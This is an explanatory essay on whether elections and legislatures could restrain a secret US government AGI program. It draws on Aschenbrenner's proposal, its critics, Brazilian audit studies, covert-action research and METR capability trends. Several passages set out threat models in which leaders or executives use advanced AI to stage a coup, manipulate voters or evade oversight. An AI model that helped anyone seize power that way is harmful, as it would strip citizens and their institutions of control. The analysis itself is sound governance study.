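# Elections and legislatures as checks on a government's secret AGI program

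## The claim that elected government is the safer holder of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, but since 2024 a number of writers have argued that the US government should take over that effort or at least direct it. Some of their reasons concern foreign spies and competition with China. They also argue that an elected government is the safer holder of AGI because voters and legislators can hold it accountable. Voters can remove a president, and a legislature can refuse funding or pass a prohibition, whereas the public has no vote on who runs a technology company.

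The argument is most plausible for a program that works in the open. But the best-known proposal is for a national security project, and governments usually keep the important parts of such projects secret. A secret AGI program is a government-directed effort to build or use AGI whose existence, abilities or uses are classified. Elections and legislatures may restrain governments in general without restraining the people who run such a program.

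### Elections, legislatures and official secrets

The executive branch of a government carries out policy. In the United States it consists of the president and the departments, military and agencies under the president. The legislature, Congress, makes the laws and approves government spending, and consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate. Americans elect the two branches separately. A president serves four years, and the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Donald Trump, who won his second election in 2024, cannot be elected again. All House seats are up for election every two years. Senators serve six years, and about a third of their seats are up each time. The most recent federal elections were on November 3, 2026. The next presidential election is on November 7, 2028, and the winner takes office the following January. Between elections,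 Congress can remove a president only through impeachment, which requires a majority in the House and then two-thirds of the Senate.

Britain has a parliamentary system, in which voters elect the legislature and the legislature in effect chooses the executive. A prime minister holds office only while a majority in the House of Commons supports the government. That majority can vote the government out without a trial or a two-thirds vote, and the governing party can replace the prime minister without a general election by choosing a new leader. A Parliament lasts at most five years, so the next general election must be held by August 2029. On paper this is the tighter check, but the majority that could dismiss a prime minister usually belongs to the prime minister's own party, and many of its members hold government jobs or hope for them.

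The executive restricts access to information by classifying it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) by how badly disclosure could damage national security. To read a classified document, an official needs a clearance for its level and a "need to know" its contents. Special access programs limit access more strictly than their classification level requires. Most of these rules come from presidential orders rather than statutes, so the executive largely decides what is secret, including information about its own conduct. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the officials who apply that rule also work for the executive.

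### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 "we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, rather than be bought outright by the state. Their relationship with the Pentagon would then be roughly like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, which he expects to follow soon after AGI.

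The chapter is mostly about espionage and war, but its discussion of accountability starts from nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that democratic societies decided long ago that elected governments control the military. He therefore considers it radical to leave such a weapon with private executives, who might even use it to overthrow the government. He wants what he calls a "sane chain of command".

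His case for trusting the government's chain of command over a company's is "simply a Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician who valued long-tried institutions over newly designed ones. He argues that courts, constitutions, checks and balances, and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have "withstood the test of hundreds of years", while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that Americans do not guard against this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

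This is a serious argument, and he does not overstate it. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he thinks the project is coming whether or not it is a good thing. He is not confident that the government would run it well, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would operate. In a footnote, he concedes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He writes that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here" and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials.

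The concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. The Manhattan Project is his leading example of how a government behaves when it sees a decisive weapon within reach, but most of the tested institutions were not operating in that case. Congress paid for the bomb while nearly all its members knew nothing about it. Two centuries of experience are good evidence about courts and legislatures that can see what they are checking, but much weaker evidence about a secret crash program. Senate confirmation would help slightly by giving senators a say in who runs the program, but they would not learn from it what the program did afterwards.

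Aschenbrenner notes in another footnote that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI would by then have taken over most of their work. In the chapter he applies this point only to companies, but it applies to presidents as well. Generals can check a president by refusing illegal orders only if the president needs them to carry out those orders.

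### Other advocates, and what they assume

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence in American politics. Congress would at least know that the program existed, because it would have set it up. But the wartime Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect that legislators would learn much after that.

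The accountability premise came into public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human oversight. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argued that elected leaders and their civilian appointees bear responsibility for the use of force: "They answer to voters. Private contractors do not". Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, warned of a "corporatocracy" and said that executives who overrode elected leaders would end up controlling foreign policy (Fortune, 2026). The AI companies concede much of this. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI holds that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also uneasy about private control, but he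 prefers joint governance to control by government alone, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*.

The Pentagon dispute was about the terms on which the military uses a product it buys. That is a narrower question than who should hold AGI, and a person could side with the Pentagon without wanting a government AGI project. The phrase "elected government" also covers more than one institution. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) distinguishes limits that the executive sets from limits that Congress sets. A secretary of defense answers to only one elected official, the president, while members of Congress answer to voters in 50 states and 435 districts.

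Schneier and Sanders (2026) go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing that the government turn the two companies into public agencies if they fail financially. The companies' research would go to something like the existing national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and their data centers would run like electric or water utilities. Schneier and Sanders argue that democratic oversight could make the most important models open, transparent and responsive to the public. Their argument depends mostly on openness, and they also reject AGI as a goal, calling it "fanciful and anti-social", so supporters of a secret AGI program cannot simply borrow their conclusion.

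The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants seizure without compensation. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI "a sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He also complains that the overwhelming majority of people have "no visibility into the labs", but they would have no visibility into a classified program either.

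### The critics' opening replies

Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates' assumptions but argue that they count against the project. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage over every other military, the few people who control it would have a similar advantage over the rest of their own country, and a coup would become far more likely. They argue that a race makes this worse because a racing state must build the system "quickly, in secret, and without public input". Even a system compatible with democracy in principle would then be developed without accountability to anyone.

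"Must" is too strong, since the United States raced the Soviet Union to the moon largely in public view. Katzke and Futerman also say elsewhere in the paper that a project of this size would be hard to hide from China, given its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. But much could still be kept secret. Voters might know that a program existed, and even see its data centers, without learning what its systems could do or what officials were using them for. Hiding those details would damage accountability more than hiding the program's existence, and would also be easier.

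Hadshar and Davidson (2024), of the research group Forethought, raise a different objection in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which compares a single merged project with several competing ones. They accept that designers could give a single project checks and balances, such as limits on its legal powers and broad transparency about its abilities and risks, but they ask what in practice would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had become very powerful. Competing labs constrain one another because each has to survive, and each has experts with a reason to expose the others' misconduct. A single project's internal checks would be policies, which the people who set them could reverse.

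Their best guess is that centralization is net bad, though they call the note rough and the overall question very unclear. They are also comparing one project with many, and a private monopoly would face the same question. Aschenbrenner could reply that presidents have commanded enough nuclear weapons to destroy the country since the 1950s and have still left office when they lost elections or reached the end of their terms. That reply depends on the analogy between nuclear weapons and AGI, but nuclear weapons are of almost no use against a court, a newspaper or a congressional committee, whereas a system that can do nearly all intellectual work could be useful against each of them.

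### What the public knows in late 2026

A full secret AGI program is hypothetical. As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that the US government is running one, though the evidence does show close and growing contact between the government and frontier AI companies. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts for "frontier AI projects" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, according to DefenseScoop. The Intercept, a news site, later had to sue for records of the military's dealings with the same four companies, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

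The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing AI models. Its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), and the White House has not disclosed what its review framework contains (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...*).

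Other government work is public. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects. The administration also says it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and the vice president repeated this when the White House announced an industry accord in September, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

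Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, works through a hypothetical seizure and points out that the Constitution requires "just compensation" for private property but does not otherwise limit what the government may take. But the government may not need to take any property. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes scenarios in which the government controls the national security uses of frontier AI while owning little or none of the companies. A secret program could therefore begin as a set of classified contracts, without a vote or a founding date.

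### Six conditions

For elections and legislatures to restrain a secret AGI program, six conditions have to hold.

1. **The conduct becomes known.** Voters can judge only what has reached the public. A few legislators may learn more in closed briefings, but then the check depends on those few.
2. **Somebody traces it to the leader.** People may learn that something happened without learning who ordered it. A program that runs through contractors gives a president a company to blame.
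3. **Somebody has the power to punish the leader or stop the program.** Voters have little direct hold on a president who cannot run again. A legislator who knows about the program but lacks the votes has little either.
4. **They want to use it.** The public may approve of the program once it hears of it, particularly if officials present it as a defense against China. Legislators from the president's party may prefer to protect the president.
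5. **They act in time.** In December 2026 the next presidential election is 23 months away. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that automate AI research to make a decade's advances in a single year.
6. **The executive obeys.** A statute, a court order or an election result restrains only officials who comply with it, and this is where Hadshar and Davidson's question bites.

The check can work even if not all the conditions come true, because a leader who expects them to may behave well in advance. But if each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, and the conditions are certainly not independent. A scandal that exposes a program may also give legislators a reason to act against it, and several conditions may fail at once if the president's party controls Congress.

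## How elections restrain leaders and what secrecy takes away

Elections restrain leaders partly through the threat of removal, which can work even if voters never carry it out. Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), defines politicians as accountable when they are obliged to act on voters' behalf and voters can reward or punish them for how they do it. A first-term president who runs a secret AGI program fits this definition, since voters can still remove that president, but they lack information about the conduct they are supposed to reward or punish.

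### Punishing conduct and selecting leaders

Robert Barro in 1973 and John Ferejohn in 1986 treated voting mainly as a way to punish incumbents. In Ferejohn's model, voters set a standard of performance and remove an incumbent who falls short. Acemoglu (2017) explains in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* that incumbents meet the standard only when what they give up by doing so is worth no more than the discounted value of staying in office. A higher standard therefore gets voters more when incumbents meet it, but incumbents meet it less often.

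Fearon pointed out that voters can also use elections to select better leaders. Politicians differ in honesty and ability, and voters can treat an incumbent's record as evidence of what that person will do next. They may remove a dishonest president because they expect an honest one to govern better, even if they have no wish to punish anyone.

Voters need different evidence to punish misconduct than to select good leaders. Punishment deters a leader only if misconduct makes removal noticeably more likely, so voters need to see results that closely track the leader's conduct before the election. Selection can work with vaguer evidence, which can build up over years. For example, voters may learn something about a president's honesty on intelligence matters from how honest the president is about the budget.

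*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies how far selecting good politicians can make up for weak punishment of bad ones. In its model, elections repeat forever, and at each one voters look at the incumbent's past performance and either keep the incumbent or draw a replacement from a pool. Some politicians always work in the voters' interest, while the rest are opportunists who enjoy office and dislike effort. Voters cannot see effort directly. If effort is not very burdensome, politicians are patient and performance reveals effort precisely, even opportunists may work hard all the time. But the same conditions also allow outcomes where opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. If these conditions do not hold well enough for opportunists to always work hard, voters still eventually remove every opportunist, find a good politician and keep that person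 permanently.

Selection succeeds in the model exactly where discipline fails, but this result depends on Kartik and colleagues' assumption that effort and shirking produce at least somewhat different public results. If officials misuse a classified program and the public record looks the same as it would have otherwise, voters learn nothing from that record, however many elections they hold. The model also has no term limits and no deadline. American voters cannot keep a good president for more than two terms, and a bad one might do lasting harm with AGI before the next election.

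Voters can still judge a president's character from everything the president does outside the secret program, which may keep some reckless candidates out of office. This works less well against a careful opportunist, who can behave impeccably in public and limit misconduct to the classified program.

### A condition for deterrence

A simple inequality shows how secrecy weakens the threat of punishment. The prospect of losing an election deters misuse of a program only if

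p × d × W > b

Here p is the chance that the public learns of the misuse before the vote, and d is the resulting drop in the leader's chance of re-election. W is the value the leader places on another term, and b is the leader's gain from the misuse, in the same units as W. The left side is the leader's expected loss. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) gives a similar condition, in which a corrupt politician behaves well only if the gain from corruption is smaller than the discounted value of a second term multiplied by the chance that voters observe the act.

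Suppose a president values another term at 100 and misusing the program at 10, and that exposure would cut the chance of re-election by 0.3. If the program operates in the open and the probability of exposure, p, is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24. That exceeds 10, so the president holds back. If the program is classified and p is 0.05, with everything else unchanged, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5, so the president goes ahead.

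With these values, the threat works only if p is above one-third. For the classified program, p is too low for angrier voters to make up the difference. Even if exposure made defeat certain (d = 1), the expected loss would be 5, half the gain.

The numbers are invented, and past leaks give only a rough idea of p for any real program. Also, p is the chance of exposing a particular misuse, which may be low even when everybody knows the program exists.

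AGI could also affect the other side of the inequality. Suppose a president used the program to secretly model voters and tailor propaganda to them, and this added 0.1 to the chance of winning the election. On the same scale, the misuse would be worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. W now appears on both sides and cancels out, so the threat works only if p × d is greater than 0.1, and for the classified program it is 0.015. Voters can normally control a president more easily if the president cares more about staying in office, but that does not help when the misuse itself is a way to stay in office.

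### Leaders who cannot run again

W is zero for a president who cannot run again. The left side of the inequality is then also zero, whatever the values of p and d, so the president's own electoral prospects provide no restraint, even on an open program. Donald Trump is in this position until January 2029. British prime ministers face no term limit, but one who has privately decided to retire is in a similar position.

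The usual reply is that leaders care about more than their own re-election. They also want to see their party win, be admired by historians, and stay out of prison. If L is everything else a leader would lose through exposure, the condition becomes p × (d × W + L) > b. With W at zero and b still at 10, L must exceed 12.5 if p is 0.8, which seems easy enough. If p is 0.05, L must exceed 200, twice the value of a whole term in the earlier example.

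This calculation somewhat understates the strength of the reply. A party's prospects depend on what voters know at the next election, but a leader's reputation can suffer decades later, when archives open, and prosecutors can act after the leader has left office. A president who expects a 50 percent chance of eventual exposure might therefore hold back even if L is only a little above 20. But prosecution is a weaker threat to an American president than it sounds. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for exercising their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. That immunity would cover much of what a president does in running a classified program.

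Brazil offers unusually good evidence on how much a final term affects corruption. Its mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money since 2001. Ferraz and Finan used audit reports from 476 municipalities to compare 270 first-term mayors with 206 second-term mayors. The reports linked 5.5 percent of the audited money to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the mayors and between their municipalities, Ferraz and Finan estimate that mayors who could run again stole 27 percent less.

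The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had the same amount of political experience, which suggests that it doesn't come from second-term mayors having had more time to learn how to steal. It also remained when the comparison included only first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and who were therefore probably just as capable as politicians. The study may understate the effect of a true final term, because Brazilian mayors can return after sitting out one term, although only 12 percent of the second-term mayors won the office again in 2008.

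The reports also listed violations that residents were unlikely to notice, such as contracts that attracted too few bidders or health money that went to teachers' salaries. First-term mayors committed just as many of these as second-term mayors, so the prospect of re-election had no detectable effect on them, although it reduced misconduct that voters could see. This result is more relevant to secret programs, but Ferraz and Finan caution that voters may also care less about these violations, so low visibility may not fully explain it. The study has no category for misconduct that is invisible but that voters would care about a great deal, as misuse of AGI could be.

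The gap between first-term and second-term mayors was almost 10 percentage points in places without a local radio station or newspaper, but only 1.4 points in places with one. This does not fit the simple inequality, under which the possibility of re-election should restrain mayors most where local media can expose them. Ferraz and Finan suggest that local media tell voters whether a mayor is corrupt by character, however he behaves this term. A corrupt mayor who expects voters to find him out anyway has less reason to restrain himself, but fewer corrupt mayors reach a second term. Local news seems to have helped these voters mainly by helping them choose better mayors.

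That does not mean re-election restrains leaders best when voters have little information. People in a town without a radio station can still see that the school has no roof. Ferraz and Finan's model assumes that voters can infer corruption either directly or from missing public services, but misuse of a classified AI system might leave nothing comparable for voters to notice.

The study also gives some support to the point about prosecution. In towns with a local judge, where punishment in court was more likely, first-term and second-term mayors differed by only about one percentage point. However, the estimated effect of a judge on second-term mayors alone was not statistically significant. Brazilian judges also didn't need a security clearance to look at a town's accounts, as a judge might for the records of a secret AGI program.

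### Whether voters punish what they learn

Exposure restrains a leader only if the leader loses votes because of it. We can use the same Brazilian audits to estimate d, because the lottery determined which towns received their reports before the October 2004 municipal elections. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied 373 municipalities whose mayors were eligible for re-election. Auditors reported on 205 of them before the vote and on the other 168 afterwards, so people in the second group voted without this information.

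On average, re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower where voters had the early reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voters already expected some corruption, and they reacted to how the report compared with their expectations. Publishing a report before the election lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points where auditors had found two corrupt violations, and by almost 14 points where they had found three. Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In towns with one station, a report of two violations lowered the chance of re-election by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17.

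Given these estimates, the value of d in the earlier example, 0.3, seems high. If exposure lowers the chance of re-election by 0.14 instead, the expected loss for the open program falls from 24 to 11.2, barely more than the gain of 10. At 0.07, the expected loss is 5.6, and the president goes ahead even though the public will probably find out. Exposure would presumably hurt the re-election chances of a president who secretly turned AGI against domestic opponents more than those of a mayor who padded two contracts. But a president also has a national party and friendly media to argue that the program was necessary.

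Results from other countries are less encouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on a coordinated set of field experiments called Metaketa I. Separate teams ran six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. A seventh, in India, did not go ahead. Within two months of an election, each team used flyers, text messages or videos to give randomly chosen voters accurate, nonpartisan information about their politicians, on subjects ranging from attendance in the legislature to misspent budgets. The researchers announced their hypotheses and methods in advance and committed to publishing whatever they found.

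The researchers sorted voters by whether the information was better or worse than they had expected. Across 24,007 observations, good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.62 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.36, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. For bad news, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5. The researchers reran the analysis in thousands of plausible variations, and under 1 percent showed a significant effect on how people voted. The information also did not change what people thought of their politicians' honesty and effort.

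A loss of 2.8 points could still decide a close election, and Dunning and colleagues estimate that their design could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. They also tested a particular kind of exposure, in which a stranger privately gives a voter a fact. In Brazil, voters learned of the audit reports from radio stations and the mayor's challengers. In one small city, the challenger handed out pamphlets about the report and displayed it on a large screen downtown, and the incumbent lost by 200 votes. The Metaketa teams tried something closer to this in three of the trials by presenting the information in public. This had a significant effect when the news was good, though one trial accounted for most of it, and no significant effect when the news was bad.

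A sensational exposure of a secret AGI program would resemble the Brazilian radio reports more than a Metaketa flyer, because every news outlet would cover it and the opposition would campaign on it. A technical disclosure might be more like the flyer. Voters could learn that an agency had given an AI system wider access to commercial data but not understand why it mattered, much as many Metaketa participants failed to take in the information they received. None of these studies tested classified conduct, whose details the government can refuse to confirm. The Brazilian mayors had no power to classify the auditors' reports.

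### Secrets that succeed

Voters might also learn of a secret program and approve of it. Americans often tell pollsters that they dislike covert action, but such polls cannot separate a dislike of secrecy from an expectation that the operation will fail. Myrick separated the two in *Why So Secretive?* (2020) with three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about the US government intervening in imaginary foreign crises, such as a rebellion against a repressive dictator. Some read that the government had informed the public, and others that it had kept the operation completely secret. They rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated them again.

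Before respondents knew the outcome, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in two experiments and by 0.9 in the third, which described military experts as agreeing that secrecy would not affect the outcome. Once respondents knew the outcome, the penalties shrank to between 0.16 and 0.55 points. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points in all three experiments, and Myrick calculates that it mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy. She did not find clear evidence that people objected more to secrecy when they read that over 80 percent of the public opposed intervening.

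These results suggest that few presidents would lose an election just because the public discovered they had run an AGI program in secret. Many voters would probably forgive the secrecy if the program had worked, especially if officials could say it had kept the country ahead of China. The value of d therefore depends on how the program turns out, and a president confident of success has less to fear from exposure. Opponents would do better to argue that the secrecy had served no military purpose, since respondents punished that kind of secrecy most.

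All the scenarios took place abroad and no American lives were lost in them, so the experiments cannot show how Americans would react if Americans were the target. Respondents also learned the outcome from a neutral narrator, whereas in a real controversy the president would claim success and the opposition would dispute it. Myrick also expects people to criticize secrecy under the other party's president and excuse it under their own.

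Voters can also infer secret actions from events, without direct evidence such as a leaked document. If a hostile government suddenly collapses and everybody knows that Washington wanted it gone, people may suspect a secret operation. This would restore some accountability, because voters could punish a president for a secret that nobody had leaked.

In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) explain how a government can escape this kind of suspicion. They define a cover story as a public action that makes people less likely to believe that a secret one produced a success. In their model, a leader can act publicly, secretly, both ways or not at all, and an audience that disapproves of the secret action sees the result. If exposure is very likely, the leader avoids secret action, and the audience attributes any unexplained success to luck. If exposure is unlikely, the audience finds an unexplained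 success suspicious and punishes the leader on circumstantial evidence alone. The leader then has a reason to add a public action that government insiders know is useless, because the audience may credit it with the success.

As an invented example, suppose voters think there is a 30 percent chance that the government used a secret program. They believe the program would succeed 60 percent of the time, that the same success would come by luck 10 percent of the time, and that direct evidence of the program would surface only 5 percent of the time. If the success occurs without direct evidence or a public effort, they should put the chance that the government used the program at about 71 percent. If there was also a public effort that voters believe would have worked half the time on its own, that chance falls to about 39 percent. It falls even if the public effort contributed nothing, as long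 as voters believe it might have.

Joseph and Malis's main case is the overthrow of President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly trained and armed 480 Guatemalans to remove him, while President Eisenhower publicly denounced Arbenz's government, pressed for a resolution against it at the Organization of American States, and imposed a naval blockade. This public pressure could help hide the CIA's role by offering another explanation for Arbenz's fall. Frank Wisner, the CIA official in charge of covert operations, had warned that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". After Arbenz fell, American officials pointed to their diplomacy. Two years later, a historian reviewing the affair credited much of the outcome to public American pressure and found little evidence that American officials had plotted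 the invasion.

The simpler, conventional explanation is that Eisenhower wanted Arbenz gone and used every available means. Joseph and Malis answer that officials had privately judged some of the public measures ineffective or even counterproductive. They also cite a telegram in which the operation's headquarters urged diplomatic approaches to maintain the fiction that the United States was not involved. This is good evidence that some officials were thinking about cover, but it does not show that cover was Eisenhower's main reason for the blockade. The model also requires an audience that punishes unscrupulous methods even when they succeed, which fits poorly with Myrick's respondents. In 1954, much of the concern was about opinion in Latin America.

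A government could plausibly explain away the results of a secret AGI program. If it made a sudden advance in codebreaking or weapons design, it could credit commercial AI, which is improving quickly, or the Genesis Mission's public work on AI for science, and hardly anyone outside the government could check. Some misuse would not need a cover story. If officials used AGI to read a rival's messages and quietly adjusted their plans, there might be no visible success to explain.

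Joseph and Malis also point out a risk in strengthening watchdogs. If people believe that journalists and monitoring groups catch most official misconduct, they will take the absence of a scandal as evidence that officials are behaving well. Voters who believed that congressional committees were closely watching a secret AGI program would have the same reason to relax, even if the committees knew very little about it.

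## Decisions taken between elections

Voters may learn exactly what a government did, but too late to stop it. Elections come on fixed dates, and voters use them to judge what has already happened. Removing a president prevents that president from acting again but does not undo earlier actions, and some uses of a secret AGI program might be irreversible.

### Acts that a later vote cannot undo

Voters gain most by removing a leader when most of the harm still lies ahead. Suppose officials use an AI system to spy on political opponents and would continue for eight years if nobody stopped them. If voters find out and replace the president after four years, they prevent half of the spying. But if officials use the system once, in an attack that disables another country's nuclear forces, replacing the president afterward prevents none of the harm, even if voters learn of the attack the next morning.

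The atomic bomb is a real example. In November 1944 Americans re-elected Franklin Roosevelt without knowing that the Manhattan Project existed. He died the following April, and American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August under his successor, Harry Truman. The next national election came 15 months later. Most Americans approved of the bombings, so Truman did not need secrecy to avoid punishment by voters. But voters had no say in the decision beforehand and could not reverse it in 1946.

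A secret AGI program could involve several decisions that later governments could not reverse. For instance, nobody can recall a model once foreign spies have copied it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American developers soon trained an AI that could replace their human researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for it and perhaps the model itself. A president who ordered such a system before securing it would be taking a risk on behalf of every later president. Other decisions, such as giving AI systems control of the networks that the rest of the government depends on, would be reversible at first but harder to reverse each year.

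An upcoming election can still deter a leader from an irreversible act, because the leader may fear defeat even if it would not undo the act. This deterrent fails if the act itself would keep the leader in power, as taking control of the vote count would.

### The electoral calendar and the speed of AI

One widely used measure of AI progress is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Models are usually several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete.

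METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 196 days, or about 6.4 months, for the best models released from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it doubles about 6.7 times (24/3.6) in a two-year congressional cycle, growing roughly a hundredfold.

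| Period | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at that rate | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2028 election to the inauguration | 74 days | 0.7 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| From December 5, 2026 to the 2028 election | 23 months | 6.4 | 85 times | 12 times |
| Congressional cycle | 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | 13 times |
| Presidential term | 4 years | 13.3 | 10,000 times | 175 times |
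| Longest British Parliament | 5 years | 16.7 | 100,000 times | 640 times |

According to Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models now reach about 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A hundredfold increase would take that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

Task length does not measure political power. METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and designs them to be self-contained so that a computer can score the results. Models do worse on messier work. A model that could complete a year-long programming project might not be able to win over a general or frighten a judge. Officials could also do serious harm with a model that had not improved since the last election.

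The trend may not last either, and the ten-thousandfold figure for a presidential term extends it far beyond any task anyone has tested. The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of the recent past. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change either way would turn the hundredfold increase into about 67-fold or 170-fold. The time horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3.

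Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete also do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The anomaly is mostly among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so it casts more doubt on comparisons with early growth than on projections from today's level.

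A more damaging criticism is that the tests do not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates built on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those that OpenAI's models manage in its own work, and 41 times the figure for Google. A fixed 33-fold gap would put real-world performance behind the estimates by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening because real-world performance is improving more slowly.

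Lifland and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from other evidence, chiefly METR's assessment that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. A week after the 2026 midterms, all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts can shift quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given only a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

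If they are right, both steps could come before the next regular U.S. federal election. But voters may have several elections in which to influence the program if Naam is right. The electoral calendar is therefore a weaker objection to a government project if AI develops slowly, although secrecy would remain a problem at any speed.

### Between the vote and the handover

A president who loses in November keeps the full powers of the office until January 20. AI would not change much in those ten or eleven weeks, even at the recent rate of progress METR has measured. The greater danger is that a defeated president no longer has to answer to voters and may want to finish or hide something before a successor takes over.

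George H. W. Bush lost the election of November 3, 1992. On December 4 he announced that he was sending troops to Somalia to protect food deliveries. On December 24 he pardoned six former officials who had faced charges over the Iran-Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. One of the six, former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, was due to go on trial 12 days later. Both decisions were public and within Bush's powers. His successor, Bill Clinton, brought the troops home, but no president can revoke a predecessor's pardon.

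An incoming president could object to a secret decision only after learning of it. In 2020 the Trump administration delayed the formal start of the transition, and Joe Biden did not receive his first presidential intelligence briefing until November 30, almost four weeks after the election. A secret AGI program could continue through such a delay without the president-elect being told about it.

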